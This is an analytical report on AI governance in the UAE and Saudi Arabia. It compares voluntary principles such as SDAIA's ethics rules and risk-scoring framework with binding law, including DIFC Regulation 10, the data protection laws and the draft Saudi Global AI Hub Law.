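# Should the UAE and Saudi Arabia replace voluntary AI principles with binding legislation?

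## The voluntary rules and the officials' case for them

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia, both Gulf monarchies, aim to become leading centres of artificial intelligence (AI) and are investing heavily in data centres, advanced chips and their own language models. Neither has a general AI law. The law firm Al Tamimi found no standalone federal AI statute in the UAE in mid-2026. *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*, a guide by the law firm CMS, reports no Saudi AI law and no announced process for enacting one.

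Officials in both countries rely mainly on soft law, meaning principles, charters, guidelines and frameworks that state expected conduct but carry no legal penalty of their own. A state issues binding legislation under its lawmaking power, and a regulator or court can enforce the duties it creates. In practice the two can overlap. A company that ignores an ethics principle on privacy faces no penalty under the principle, but the same conduct may break a data protection law and bring a fine. A ministry can also make a guideline binding on a supplier by copying it into a procurement contract.

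Some lawyers, analysts and legislators want statutory duties for high-risk and frontier AI. High-risk AI is AI whose use can seriously affect people's safety, rights or opportunities, such as in lending, hiring or medicine. Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose models, whose risks do not depend on one particular use. Officials have mostly favoured rules that allow the technology to spread and are easy to revise.

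### Who makes law

The UAE, a federation of seven emirates, enacts many of its important federal statutes as decree-laws, which the president issues after Cabinet approval. The Federal National Council, a partly elected assembly, can debate bills but cannot veto them. Each emirate also legislates on matters that the constitution leaves to it. In Saudi Arabia the king enacts laws by royal decree, normally after the Council of Ministers and the appointed Shura Council have studied a draft. Ministries and agencies in both countries then write the implementing regulations, and a statute may have very little effect without them. No parliament in either country can hold up a law that the leadership wants, so the bargaining that slows AI bills in Brussels or Washington does little to explain why the two countries have relied on voluntary rules.

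Federal civil and commercial law does not apply in the UAE's financial free zones, though federal criminal law does. The two main zones, the Dubai International Financial Centre (DIFC) and Abu Dhabi Global Market, have their own civil and commercial laws, regulators and courts. The DIFC already has a binding rule on personal data in autonomous systems, Regulation 10. The law firm Morgan Lewis reports in *UAE Establishes Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data* (2026) that the zones' data protection commissioners act without reference to the federal data law and regularly issue decisions and sanctions. A federal AI statute that created civil duties would therefore not apply in the zones, where many of the country's banks and investment firms are located, unless the zones adopted matching rules.

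On 14 June 2026 Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the UAE's prime minister and the ruler of Dubai, announced a Federal Authority for AI and Data that reports to the Cabinet. It combines the federal AI office, the digital government arm of the telecoms regulator and a data office that, according to Morgan Lewis, never became fully operational. The minister of state for AI leads the new authority, which can propose legislation, set standards and press federal bodies to comply. It is unclear whether it can make rules for private companies, inspect them or punish them, and the law firm Al Tamimi expects its practical influence to depend on whether it has those powers. The firm thinks a comprehensive AI law, sector rules, guidance or a mixture are all still possible.

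Saudi Arabia centralised earlier. A royal order created the Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority (SDAIA), and Cabinet Resolution No. 292 of December 2019 put it in charge of AI policies, standards and controls and of monitoring compliance with them. White & Case lawyers, writing in JD Supra's *AI Watch Global Regulatory Tracker*, read the royal order as also giving SDAIA an overarching power to create AI regulations. If they are right, SDAIA could issue regulations but has chosen to rely on guidance. SDAIA also has the job of promoting AI, which gives it reasons to prefer rules that do not slow adoption. Its stated mission is to make the kingdom a global leader among data-driven economies, and it runs a national centre that develops AI systems.

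### The UAE's strategy and charter

The UAE Government's *UAE National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence 2031* is an economic plan. The first of its eight objectives is to build a reputation as an AI destination, and the second is to strengthen priority industries by deploying AI in them. Governance and regulation come eighth. Digital Watch's *The UAE National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence 2031* gives the target as AED 335 billion (about $91 billion) of economic growth. The strategy assigns work to ministries and public bodies, while private firms appear mostly as investors and partners. A company cannot breach the strategy, and the consequences of the country missing its target are political.

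The UAE Charter for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence comes closer to a code of conduct. Its twelve principles include safety, algorithmic bias, data privacy, transparency, human oversight and accountability. The wording is soft throughout. For example, the UAE Government summary states that the country "encourages modifying or removing systems that pose risks". The summary doesn't specify who decides that a system is risky or who removes it, and it includes no penalty or enforcing body. Only the twelfth principle, on treaties and applicable laws, connects with enforceable duties, and those already exist without the charter. The expected outcomes include attracting investment and improving the country's place in global rankings, so the charter also advertises the UAE to investors.

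### SDAIA's AI Ethics Principles

Saudi Arabia's equivalent is longer and much more specific. SDAIA opened a draft for consultation in September 2022, as Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia announces AI Ethics Principles for public consultation* (2022) reported, and approved the final text a year later. Lexis' *Saudi Arabia* (2023) recorded SDAIA's announcement of the final version. The White & Case tracker still described the text as a draft in 2024, but other firms treat it as final.

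The text covers public bodies, companies, non-profits, researchers, workers, consumers, and anybody else who designs, deploys, uses or is affected by AI in the kingdom. Under its seven principles, AI systems should treat people fairly, keep data private and secure, respect human rights and cultural values, benefit society and the environment, work reliably and safely, and reach decisions that people can follow, and those who build and run the systems should answer for the results. SDAIA attached controls to each principle for four stages of a system's life, from planning to monitoring. Under fairness, for instance, a developer should compare how a model performs for different groups and leave out sensitive attributes of disadvantaged people. Under transparency, people affected by a decision should get an explanation and a way to complain.

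SDAIA then sorted systems into four tiers. The fullest account comes from three Latham & Watkins lawyers, Meenagh, Koroleva and Tucker (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Law*:

- Little or no risk, such as a spam filter: no restrictions, though SDAIA recommends ethical compliance.
- Limited risk: the principles apply.
- High risk to basic rights: the developer must also pass conformity assessments before and after release and meet any relevant statutory requirements.
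- Unacceptable risk, such as social profiling, exploiting children or distorting behaviour: not allowed.

Organisations that adopt the principles must also fill four internal roles: a head of AI ethics (the chief executive or chief data officer), a compliance officer, a responsible AI officer and an assessor who audits the systems.

Saudi Arabia's AI principles read like a statute. Legalcommunity MENA's *Saudi Arabia's AI Ethics Principles 2.0* describes some systems as "required to comply" and others as "prohibited", and notes that SDAIA removed a waiver contained in an earlier version. Morrison Foerster's *Saudi Arabia* adds that the text presents SDAIA as the enforcement authority. But Meenagh and colleagues concluded that the principles are not legally binding, found no specific penalties for breaking them, and knew of no SDAIA enforcement power tied to them. SDAIA may measure compliance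 and carry out audits, and can then award a "motivational badge" for good progress. Registration with SDAIA is optional.

A company that built a social scoring system would violate an official ban but face no penalty unless another law covered its conduct. For the high-risk tier, SDAIA gave no examples of systems and no details of the conformity assessments, so a bank that wanted its credit model to comply could not tell from the text what it would have to do to pass.

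### Scoring a risk under the Saudi framework

SDAIA's National AI Risk Management Framework partly fills that gap by providing a method. Sources disagree about its date. *What Saudi Arabia's AI risk management framework means for organisations*, by the law firm Gowling WLG, puts publication in April 2026. Arab News' *Kingdom launches framework for responsible AI adoption* (2026), citing the state news agency, reported the launch on 14 July, and Digital Policy Alert's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority adopted National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* gives the same day for its adoption. Most likely SDAIA completed or posted the document in April and launched it formally in July. The three-month difference would determine whose conduct a statute covered, but no duty under this framework started on either date.

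The framework covers all government and private organisations in the kingdom, and SDAIA wrote it for developers, operators and policymakers. An organisation first describes the system and its uses. It then lists the risks under seven headings, including bias, privacy, misinformation and loss of human control, scores each risk, decides how to treat it, and monitors the system after launch. To score a risk, the organisation multiplies its ranks on two four-step scales. Likelihood runs from rare to near-certain within a year, and impact runs from low to catastrophic. SDAIA reserves the catastrophic level for the gravest harms, such as danger to the public, loss of basic rights or a major leak of sensitive data.

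| Likelihood in a year | Low impact (1) | Medium impact (2) | High impact (3) | Catastrophic impact (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare, under 1% (1) | 1, low | 2, low | 3, medium | 4, medium |
| Unlikely, 1–10% (2) | 2, low | 4, medium | 6, medium | 8, high |
| Likely, 10–50% (3) | 3, medium | 6, medium | 9, high | 12, high |
| Near-certain, 50% or more (4) | 4, medium | 8, high | 12, high | 16, catastrophic |

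SDAIA gives the example of a government agency whose staff use a language model to draft internal memos and reports. One risk is that the model invents a figure and the human reviewer misses it. To illustrate the scoring, suppose the agency puts the chance of this at 10 to 50 percent a year, which is a likelihood of 3, and rates a wrong number in an internal memo as medium impact, which is a 2. Multiplying the two gives 6, a medium risk. The agency can avoid the risk, reduce it, transfer part of it by contract or insurance, or accept it. If it orders reviewers to check every number against a source and the likelihood falls to 2, the remaining score is 4, still medium. A manager then formally decides whether to approve, restrict or stop the system. Gowling WLG reports that all eight risks in SDAIA's example come out as medium.

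The arithmetic uses ranks rather than amounts, a weakness that matters for dangerous systems. Between "rare" and "near-certain", the probability rises more than fiftyfold while the score only quadruples. A rare threat to public safety scores 4, the same as a trivial fault that happens nearly every year. A catastrophe with a 45 percent chance of happening each year scores 12, below the top band. The framework covers general-purpose models, and the worst fears about frontier AI concern unlikely events with extreme consequences, where this scoring is least useful. Managers may look beyond the score, but they are not required to.

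An organisation that ignores the framework faces no penalty under it. When SDAIA presented it to 45 public and private entities, Alriyadh Daily's *SDAIA Showcases National AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) described it as a "guiding methodology". The US International Trade Administration's *Saudi Arabia ICT* had earlier told American exporters that a draft outlined "compliance requirements", which may have made the framework sound stricter than it is. Gowling WLG expects the framework to shape later enforcement and liability decisions. This is a forecast, but it seems plausible because a court looking for a standard of reasonable care would now find a published one.

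### The UAE's reasons

Omar Al Olama, who became the world's first AI minister in 2017, has given the fullest public defence of the UAE's approach. "Can we wait 20 years to govern AI?" he asked a Dubai audience in October 2023. He thought that would be too late. He also said it was impossible to govern AI as such, because a self-driving car needs different rules from a language model. Cabral's *'Big catastrophe' looms if it takes too long to regulate AI* reported that Al Olama wanted governments to regulate AI by its uses, sector by sector.

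That is an argument about how to write rules, and a legislature could accept it and still pass separate statutes on vehicles and lending. The argument also fits frontier AI badly. Three months later, in his TIME article *I Was the First AI Minister in History* (2024), Al Olama wrote that he feared rogue AI paralysing critical infrastructure, deepfakes destroying trust in information, and cyberattacks killing many people. Those dangers come from what a model can do, whichever sector it was built for.

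The article contains his main case against conventional legislation. He wrote that traditional regulation takes years to formulate, and that an act that takes effect so late is neither agile nor effective. He argued that a single country cannot manage a global technology, so governments should agree on a few universal rules, as simple as Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, and build detailed legislation on top of them. He also said officials need to understand AI before they regulate it. He had already told a Fortune conference in Abu Dhabi that governments should train their own professionals to regulate well (Hetzner, 2023, *World’s first AI minister likens risk of overregulation to calligraphers*).

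Al Olama wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for an AI catastrophe to regulate it," citing the Chernobyl and Tenerife disasters, after which governments tightened nuclear and aviation safety. Both industries are among the most strictly licensed anywhere, so his precedents favour binding rules. His faith in simple laws is less convincing. He imagined an AI with two critically ill patients and resources for one, and held that under Asimov's first law, which forbids a robot to let a human come to harm, the choice would go to a doctor. Taken literally, the law forbids both choices and doesn't mention a doctor. Somebody still has to write a rule that a human decides, and specify who is accountable if the hospital ignores it.

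At the Abu Dhabi conference, Al Olama had also offered a historical warning. He said that in 1515 calligraphers afraid for their jobs, scholars afraid of false Qurans and advisers afraid of the unknown persuaded the Ottoman sultan to ban the printing press, and that the Middle East went without it for 200 years. But historians know of no surviving copy of the 1515 decree, and any ban was partial, because Jewish printers were working in Istanbul from the 1490s and Armenian printers from 1567. Muslim printers did not open a press for Ottoman Turkish books there until the 1720s, though other causes, such as the strength of the manuscript trade, may explain some of the delay. Al Olama's example is also an outright ban on a technology, which nobody who wants tests for medical or lending AI is proposing.

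Britain's "red flag" law, another standard example of overregulation, is slightly more convincing. The Locomotive Act of 1865 limited self-propelled road vehicles to four miles an hour in the country and two in towns, and required a person to walk ahead with a red flag. Parliament wrote the act for heavy steam engines, and it may well have discouraged lighter vehicles for decades. But Parliament dropped the flag requirement in 1878 and freed light vehicles from the old limits in 1896, soon after the first petrol cars arrived. In 1903 it introduced vehicle registration and driving licences, and British motoring grew under those binding rules. The episode supports writing statutes that a government can revise quickly.

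By its own account, the UAE can change its laws quickly. *UAE outlines approach to AI governance amid regulation debate* (Arab News, 2026) reports that Maryam Al-Hammadi, a minister of state and secretary-general of the Cabinet, told the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that the country had changed 90 percent of its laws in four years. That figure is hard to reconcile with the idea that statutes inevitably become outdated too fast for AI. It needs careful interpretation, though, because a "change" could be a new code or one corrected clause. Frequent changes to the law also make it harder for companies to plan.

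The UAE's data protection law is better evidence of slowness. It took effect in January 2022, but by June 2026 the government had still not issued the regulations needed to make it work. Officials revised nine in ten laws over roughly the same period, yet left unfinished one of the laws most relevant to AI. The UAE can pass laws quickly, but it is then slow to write the detailed rules and choose an enforcer, and soft law does not solve that problem.

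Al-Hammadi also described an AI model that the government is developing to help draft legislation, gather comments on proposed laws and suggest improvements. She said human accountability, transparency, privacy and constitutional safeguards are fixed conditions, and that for now AI can advise while "the human is in command". Officials hope to have a version that other countries can use within two years. If the model works, drafting time will be an even weaker reason to avoid a statute. It would help less with Al Olama's other concern, that officials may not yet know what to require. Two of Al-Hammadi's fellow panellists made a different case. Argentina's deregulation minister, Federico Sturzenegger, wanted regulators to deal with problems as they arise, and Meta's Joel Kaplan blamed Europe's loss of competitiveness on its focus on possible harms. Sturzenegger's approach is hard to reconcile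 with Al Olama's warning about catastrophe.

### The Saudi reasons

Saudi officials have said much less against legislation. SDAIA's president, Abdullah Al-Ghamdi, told a Seoul summit in May 2024 that open-source AI speeds up innovation but needs "strong regulatory frameworks", and he called for strict data protection laws under common global standards, adapted to each country (Arab News, *SDAIA chief calls for strong legal frameworks to mitigate AI risks*, 2024). In February 2026 he described AI as a "trusted national capability" that should improve government services and competitiveness (Arab News, *SDAIA president says Saudi Arabia is building an integrated AI ecosystem*, 2026). That July, in Geneva, he backed international efforts to strengthen AI governance (Arab News, *Kingdom highlights responsible AI governance in Geneva talks*, 2026).

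SDAIA's spokesman, Saeed Al-Shahrani, said in September 2026 that the kingdom no longer focuses only on adopting AI and now helps to develop the frameworks for its ethics and governance. In Al-Eqtisadiah's *سدايا* (2026), he cited as proof that SDAIA began work on its principles in 2021, the year UNESCO adopted its own. SDAIA measures its output in documents and had produced ten on AI governance by June 2026, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *SDAIA Builds Regulatory Environment for Data, AI to Promote Responsible Use*. That count shows SDAIA has been active, but it is not evidence that companies have changed what they do.

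SDAIA gave the most substantial Saudi reason for voluntary rules when it introduced its risk framework. It argued in Alriyadh Daily's *SDAIA Introduces National Framework for Managing AI Risks* that AI risks can emerge unexpectedly, change over time and be hard to explain or reproduce. This is a good reason not to fix technical tests in a royal decree, where they would soon be out of date, but a weaker reason to leave the assessment itself optional. A short statute could require a hospital to assess its AI diagnostic system and report serious failures, while letting SDAIA update the assessment method as often as it liked.

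The Saudi communications regulator, CST, describes its July 2026 guide for technology companies, *الدليل التوعوي لتبني الذكاء الاصطناعي لدى الشركات التقنية* (2026), as non-binding. In the same passage, it reminds companies that they remain responsible for complying with the laws and regulations that already apply to them.

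## What existing law already requires of AI systems

The regulator's reminder reflects a common view among Gulf lawyers. Al Tamimi & Company's *What's Ahead For Digital And Data Regulation Across MENA* (2026) predicted that AI in the region would be governed this year mainly by general private law, data protection law and sector rules, with contracts filling in the detail. If those laws are strong enough, an AI statute would mostly duplicate them. Their strength depends on whether a system uses personal data and, in the UAE, on where the company using it is registered.

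### The data protection laws

Federal Decree-Law No. 45 of 2021, the UAE data protection law, covers the mainland and any free zone without a data law of its own. The DIFC has its own Data Protection Law, whose current version dates from 2020, and Abu Dhabi Global Market has similar regulations. Saudi Arabia's Personal Data Protection Law became fully enforceable on 14 September 2024. All of these laws resemble the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and place most duties on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. For a credit model, the controller is normally the lender, even if another firm built the model.

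| | UAE mainland | DIFC | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Consent, or an exception such as a contract | Consent, contract, legitimate interests and others | Consent, or an exception such as a contract or legitimate interests |
| Notice | Purpose and recipients, before processing | Purpose, recipients and rights, plus the Regulation 10 notice | Purpose and legal basis, by the time of collection |
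| Security | Protective measures; breach reports with no set deadline | Protective measures; breach reports as soon as practicable | Protective measures; breach reports within 72 hours |
| Impact assessment | For high-risk technology and some automated profiling | For high-risk processing | For sensitive data and some large-scale automated decisions, among others |
| Automated decisions | Right to object, with exceptions, and to ask for human review | Right to object and to ask for manual review, with exceptions | No general right to object; if the company relies on consent, the consent must be explicit |
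| Transfers abroad | To approved countries, or under a contract, consent or another exception | To approved jurisdictions, or with safeguards such as standard clauses | For permitted purposes, to approved countries or with safeguards |
| Regulator | The data office, now part of the Federal Authority for AI and Data | Commissioner of Data Protection | SDAIA |
| Penalties | None until the Cabinet sets them | Fines, directions and court-ordered compensation | Warnings, and fines of up to SAR 5 million (about $1.3 million), which can double for repeat violations |

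On the UAE mainland, no authority enforces these duties yet. Chambers' *Investing In... 2026* (2026) describes the law as in force but unenforced until the government issues its implementing regulations. Eduverse's *UAE — Personal Data Protection Law (Federal Decree-Law 45/2021)*, a guide for education technology firms to the law's Arabic text, found no such regulations on the official legislation portal on 20 September 2026, more than four years after the law's deadline of about March 2022.

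The delay leaves large gaps. Companies have six months to comply from the day the regulations appear, so that period has not started. The law contains no fines, because Article 26 leaves the violations and penalties to a Cabinet resolution. Morgan Lewis adds that the government has never clearly named a supervisor for the private sector. Eduverse nevertheless considers the main duties already in force, and other regulators can use them. Abu Dhabi's education department, for example, requires private schools to vet their software suppliers and tell those suppliers that the data law applies to them. A supplier that ignores the law could lose a school's business, even though nobody can fine it under that law.

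Saudi Arabia is much further along in enforcing its data protection law. SDAIA announced in January 2026 that its committees had issued 48 decisions over the previous year (Clyde & Co, *Enforcement of the Saudi Personal Data Protection Law is live*, 2026; A&O Shearman, *Enforcement of the Saudi Personal Data Protection Law*). Once SDAIA notifies a company of an alleged violation, the company has five days to respond, and its representative must prove their authority on an electronic platform before they can read the claim. The committees can demand confidential records and appoint technical experts, which would matter in a dispute over how a model reached its output. A company has 60 days to appeal to a court.

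SDAIA has issued both fines and warnings, according to the Saudi newspaper Okaz. Saleh, Ahmad and colleagues (2025), in *Data Protection and Privacy 2025*, found little public information about individual cases, and it is unclear how many of the 48 involved AI. The total does show that companies now face a real risk of punishment for misusing data. The most serious offence, disclosing sensitive data to harm someone or for personal gain, can also lead to prison.

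### Regulation 10

Regulation 10, an addition to the DIFC's data protection rules, took effect on 1 September 2023. Clyde & Co's *DIFC enacts landmark regulation for autonomous and semi-autonomous systems* (2023) calls it one of the first legislative provisions in the UAE to mention AI.

Regulation 10 of the DIFC's data protection regulations applies to any machine-based "system" that works at least partly autonomously, can process personal data and generates output from it. Under the text in AGORA's *DIFC Data Protection Regulations, Regulation 10* (2023), a "deployer" is anyone who directs such a system or benefits from it, even if another company hosts and runs it. An "operator" is a provider that runs or supervises the system for a deployer. The deployer has the responsibilities of a controller, and the operator has those of a processor, a company that handles data on a controller's behalf.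 A bank that buys credit scores from an AI vendor is therefore a deployer, with a controller's duties. Mayer Brown's *AI Regulation in the DIFC* (2026) points out that an avatar can also bring a system under the rule if it looks or behaves like an identifiable person.

When people first use an app or website that runs a system of this kind, the deployer or operator must give them a clear notice. It has to cover:

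- whether the system can process their data without human direction or set new purposes for itself, and within what limits;
- what output it produces and how the company uses that output;
- what safeguards its designers built in, and which codes, certifications or principles they followed;
- how using the system affects people's data rights.

The codes can include UNESCO's or the OECD's, which are voluntary. But Mayer Brown warns that if a company claims to follow them and doesn't, the false statement may itself lead to an investigation. The notice duty therefore gives voluntary codes some legal force without making them compulsory.

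People affected by a system can also ask for evidence of the algorithm that triggers human intervention when a result may be unfair or discriminatory, and for an assessment of the risk of bias. The company may redact trade secrets, but the Commissioner can demand the full version. The company must also keep a register of its uses of AI and of where the data goes.

In the DIFC, a system that may affect people must be ethical, fair, transparent, secure and accountable by design, and a company may not use or offer it commercially unless its design complies. The UAE charter uses similar language without this restriction. These terms are vague. For example, a lender could aim for equal approval rates across nationalities, or for equal default rates among the people it approves. If the groups' underlying default rates differ, it usually can't achieve both, and the regulation's call to treat everyone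 "equally and fairly" doesn't specify which one the law requires.

The strictest conditions apply to high-risk processing. Nobody may use or offer a system commercially for such processing unless the Commissioner has set audit and certification requirements, the system meets all of them, it processes data solely for purposes that humans defined or approved, and the company has appointed an Autonomous Systems Officer. The officer has roughly the status and tasks of a data protection officer. A company must satisfy every condition because the regulation joins them with "and", although Mayer Brown lists them with "or".

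These conditions also use "high-risk" in a narrow sense. The DIFC law defines the term in four parts, and the conditions refer only to the part about new or different technologies that materially increase the risk to people's data or rights, or make those rights harder to use. Automated profiling with legal effects is in another part, so an old automated credit scorecard might not be covered, though a new machine-learning credit model easily could be.

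Read literally, the regulation banned this kind of high-risk AI until the Commissioner wrote the certification rules, but the DIFC planned to wait more than two years before enforcing it. Waystone's *A Guide to AI Regulation in the DIFC* reported that enforcement would start early in 2026, and Noqta's *Dubai's DIFC Tightens AI Data Rules as Regulation 10 Enters Full Enforcement* (2026) gives the date as 1 January. By then the DIFC had published a certification framework and opened an "accelerator" where firms could test their systems against the rule. But in November 2025 it had approved only one external certifier, according to Pinsent Masons' *A closer look at Regulation 10 (including certification requirements)* (2025), and in January 2026 Mayer Brown still expected more guidance on certification.

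The regulator behind the rule is active. DIFC's *Supervision & Enforcement* lists 331 inspections in 2024 and four decision notices following investigations between 2022 and 2025. It also lists 237 decisions on administrative fines in 2023 and 2024, for basic failures such as not renewing a registration or not answering the Commissioner. These actions all came before the planned start of Regulation 10 enforcement, so they give little idea of how the Commissioner will judge an unfair algorithm.

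The DIFC is revising the rule. Hadef & Partners' *AI and data privacy proposed changes to the DIFC Data Protection Regulations* describes a draft that adds safety, including protection from physical harm, to the design principles. Companies that don't need an Autonomous Systems Officer would still have to put someone in charge of compliance, and a new Regulation 11 would let the Commissioner recognise outside certification schemes. The consultation closed on 18 July 2026, and in August Noqta described the changes as moving towards enactment.

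Regulation 10 is the closest the UAE has come to testing a national AI law, though the test is limited. It suggests that enforcing the duties is harder than writing them. The DIFC had its own courts, a working commissioner and a data law modelled on Britain's, and still needed over two years to prepare for enforcement. A federal regulator would have to certify AI in hospitals and factories as well as banks. If the federal statute copied the DIFC's wording, those users would face either a temporary ban or a law that everyone ignored.

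The trial is much weaker evidence on whether binding rules deter investment. Many DIFC companies are financial firms that already expect close supervision, and enforcement has barely begun. The trial also tests only one kind of duty. *B3. Dubai International Financial Centre* (Global Privacy Assembly, 2024), the zone's own account, presents Regulation 10 as extra measures within a company's data protection programme.

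### One rejected loan application in three places

Suppose a lender's AI system rejects a loan application and no employee looks at it.

In mainland Dubai, a loan applicant rejected by a bank's algorithm probably can't use the UAE data protection law to get a human review. The law lets people object to automated decisions that seriously affect them and ask for a human review, but it excludes banking and credit data that has its own legislation. Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026* (2026) lists the 2025 Central Bank law as the one that governs bank customers' data. The applicant can complain to the bank and then to Sanadak, the ombudsman for banking and insurance, and the Central Bank can penalise the lender for breaking its rules. The Central Bank and other financial regulators have also published non-binding guidance on new technologies, including AI. If a landlord rejected the same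 person by algorithm, the data law would normally apply and give them the right to a human review, but there is no working regulator to enforce it.

In the DIFC, the applicant can demand a manual review and a non-technical explanation of how the system used their data. They can also ask for the lender's assessment of the risk of bias and, if the system's use counts as high-risk, find out whether it is certified. If the lender refuses, the applicant can complain to the Commissioner, who can investigate, mediate, give directions and impose fines. According to DIFC's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the Commissioner's office closes most investigations within six months, and most settlements involve an apology, a release of information or something similar. Either side can appeal to the DIFC Courts within 30 days. An applicant who has suffered damage can ask the courts for compensation, but none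 of these rights entitles them to the loan. Christie's *DIFC enacts amendments to Data Protection Law* describes amendments that took effect on 15 July 2025 and strengthened individual rights further.

In Riyadh, a loan applicant rejected by an automated system can ask for a copy of their data and have errors corrected, which may be enough if the model treated a repaid debt as outstanding. If the lender relied on consent to process the data, that consent had to be explicit, both because the lender used credit data and because the decision was fully automated. The data law gives the applicant no general right to a human review or to the reasons for the rejection. They can complain to SDAIA, whose committees can fine the lender, and they can sue for compensation if a violation harmed them. The Saudi Central Bank can act separately under its own lending rules. SDAIA's ethics principles call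 for an explanation, but they set no penalty for refusing one.

The applicant in the DIFC is in the strongest position, and more people may soon have the same protection. Jain (2026), in *UAE eases rules for financial free zones to do business on mainland*, reports that a new federal decree-law lets firms in the financial zones serve mainland customers. The DIFC data law applies to companies incorporated in the zone wherever they process data. Two neighbours in mainland Dubai could therefore be refused loans by similar models but have very different data rights, because one applied to a DIFC lender and the other to a mainland bank.

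### Harm without personal data

Suppose an AI system controls the pressure in a cooling plant using only sensor readings. It misjudges one reading and bursts a pipe, injuring a worker. Because the system processed no personal data, the duties to have a legal basis, give notice, assess the impact and allow objections would not apply, and neither would the limits on sending data abroad. Regulation 10 and its proposed safety principle would not apply even if the plant were in the DIFC, because both cover only systems that process personal data.

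The worker could still claim compensation. Civil law in both countries makes people pay for harm they wrongfully cause, and places extra responsibility on those in charge of machinery or other things that need special care. That rule suits a pressure system quite well, but it is less clear how a court would apply it to software that gives bad advice, or how it would divide the blame between the plant's owner and the model's developer. Al Tamimi & Company expects disputes over harmful output and advises companies to settle accuracy thresholds, audit rights and control over model updates by contract. Those clauses protect the businesses that sign them more than they protect an injured worker. Liability also applies after the accident, so it gives companies a reason to test their systems but does not require them to.

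If an intruder had tampered with the controls, prosecutors in either country could charge them under cybercrime law. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in United Arab Emirates* lists the 2021 cybercrime law, which punishes unauthorised access and misuse of data, among the laws that already apply to AI. In Saudi Arabia, the National Cybersecurity Authority enforces the equivalent law and the Public Prosecution Office handles prosecution, according to Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025). These laws mainly target people who attack or abuse systems, so they offer the worker very little if nobody broke in and the model simply made a mistake.

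Sector rules can require safety measures before harm occurs, but only where a regulator has written such rules. Autonomous vehicles are the clearest example. A 2023 Dubai law requires operators of these vehicles to hold a licence and makes them liable for damage the vehicles cause. Saudi Arabia's transport authority has run 12-month robotaxi pilots with live tracking and safety officers, according to Al Tamimi & Company. The Saudi highway code now includes a volume on autonomous vehicles, and the country's standards body has drafted technical regulations that would require vehicles to pass conformity checks.

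A 2018 UAE decree-law allows interim licences for projects that existing law doesn't cover. CMS describes these licences as a way to pilot and expand new AI services. The government could attach safety conditions to such a licence. Those conditions would bind companies that needed a licence, but not a factory that installed the same software without one.

The UAE is also willing to bind technology companies when it sees a clear danger. Hadef & Partners' *Understanding and complying with the UAE Federal Data Protection Law* lists a 2025 decree-law on children's digital safety among the country's recent consumer protections, and the UAE has chosen to ban under-15s from social media. Media companies can be fined up to AED 1 million (about $270,000) for the most serious breaches of federal media rules. Officials therefore can't easily argue that binding rules are unsuited to fast-changing technology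 in general, and would need to explain why AI is different.

The clearest gap in these laws concerns general-purpose models. If a customer uses one to find a flaw in a power company's network and shut the network down, the customer has committed a crime in both countries. But neither country's data protection or cybercrime law requires the developer to check before release whether the model could do this. The power company could sue the developer for negligence, but it would have to persuade a court that a careful developer would have checked.

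## The Saudi proposals and the arguments for a statute

Saudi Arabia has published two drafts on AI, but neither appears to fill that gap. In April 2025 CST, the communications regulator, published a draft Global AI Hub Law, which would be a statute but has almost nothing to do with how AI systems behave. A year later SDAIA published a draft Responsible AI Policy. It contains detailed duties for AI developers, but it is not a statute. Neither draft is in force.

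### The draft Global AI Hub Law

CST (2025) presented the draft law as a way to attract investment in data centres and AI, and took comments from 14 April to 14 May 2025. The draft relies on data embassies, which are data centres in one country where, by agreement, another country's law governs the stored data. Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies* traces the idea to a 2017 agreement between Estonia and Luxembourg. Estonia keeps backups of important state databases in Luxembourg so that its government can keep working if an attack destroys the originals. The Saudi version is much more commercial, because cloud and AI companies could use it too.

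The draft Global AI Hub Law defines a "hub" as a data centre or a physically separate part of one. Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025) and CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* (2025) explain how the three types of hub differ. A "guest country" is a foreign state that has signed a bilateral agreement with Saudi Arabia, while a "designated foreign state" needs only Saudi approval.

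| | Private hub | Extended hub | Virtual hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | The guest country | An approved operator | An approved service provider incorporated in Saudi Arabia |
| Who uses it | Only the guest country | The operator and its subscribers | The provider's customers |
| Whose law governs the data | The guest country's | The guest country's | That of the designated foreign state where the customer lives or is incorporated |
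| Agreement needed | Bilateral agreement | Bilateral agreement, plus one with the operator | Saudi approval of the provider and the foreign state |
| Immunities | Similar to an embassy's | Unclear, but possibly similar | None |

Suppose a French insurer stores its customers' files in a virtual hub near Riyadh, and Saudi Arabia has approved France as a designated state. French law would govern the files, and only French courts and authorities would have jurisdiction over them. According to *KSA*, a note for the law firm Bird & Bird (O'Connell, 2025), Saudi authorities would help enforce a French court's final order to disclose a file.

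The Saudi state would keep several powers, including the right to enter a private hub in an emergency such as a fire. Pinsent Masons' *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with ‘AI hub’ law* quotes a broader provision on virtual hubs, which would let Saudi authorities act if they reasonably considered that hosting some content might harm the kingdom or another state, or interfere in another state's internal affairs. That could easily cover the archive of an exiled opposition group.

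The Council of Ministers could also end any hub arrangement to protect national security or sovereignty, or if diplomatic relations broke down. Virtual hub customers would then have at least 120 days to move their data. That may be enough time for an insurer to copy its files elsewhere, but an AI company would struggle to replace a large cluster of chips that quickly.

Lawyers disagreed about whether the draft was an AI law. Al Tamimi & Company's *Saudi Arabia Unveils Draft AI Law* (2025) described it as a law on artificial intelligence that would make the kingdom a hub for developing AI systems. But O'Connell and CMS pointed out that "AI" appears only in the title, while the text refers to "advanced technologies". In its later guide to Saudi AI law, CMS concluded that the draft did not propose a framework for regulating AI. CMS is right, because the draft settles which country's laws and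 courts apply to stored data and software but creates no rules for AI systems themselves.

Foreign law could still impose AI duties in a hub. Nils Rauer, a Frankfurt lawyer at Pinsent Masons, welcomed the prospect of applying the EU's AI Act there. The draft counts software and applications as customer content, so European duties might apply to the French insurer's claims model. Foreign law would add no AI duties for a customer whose home country has no AI law.

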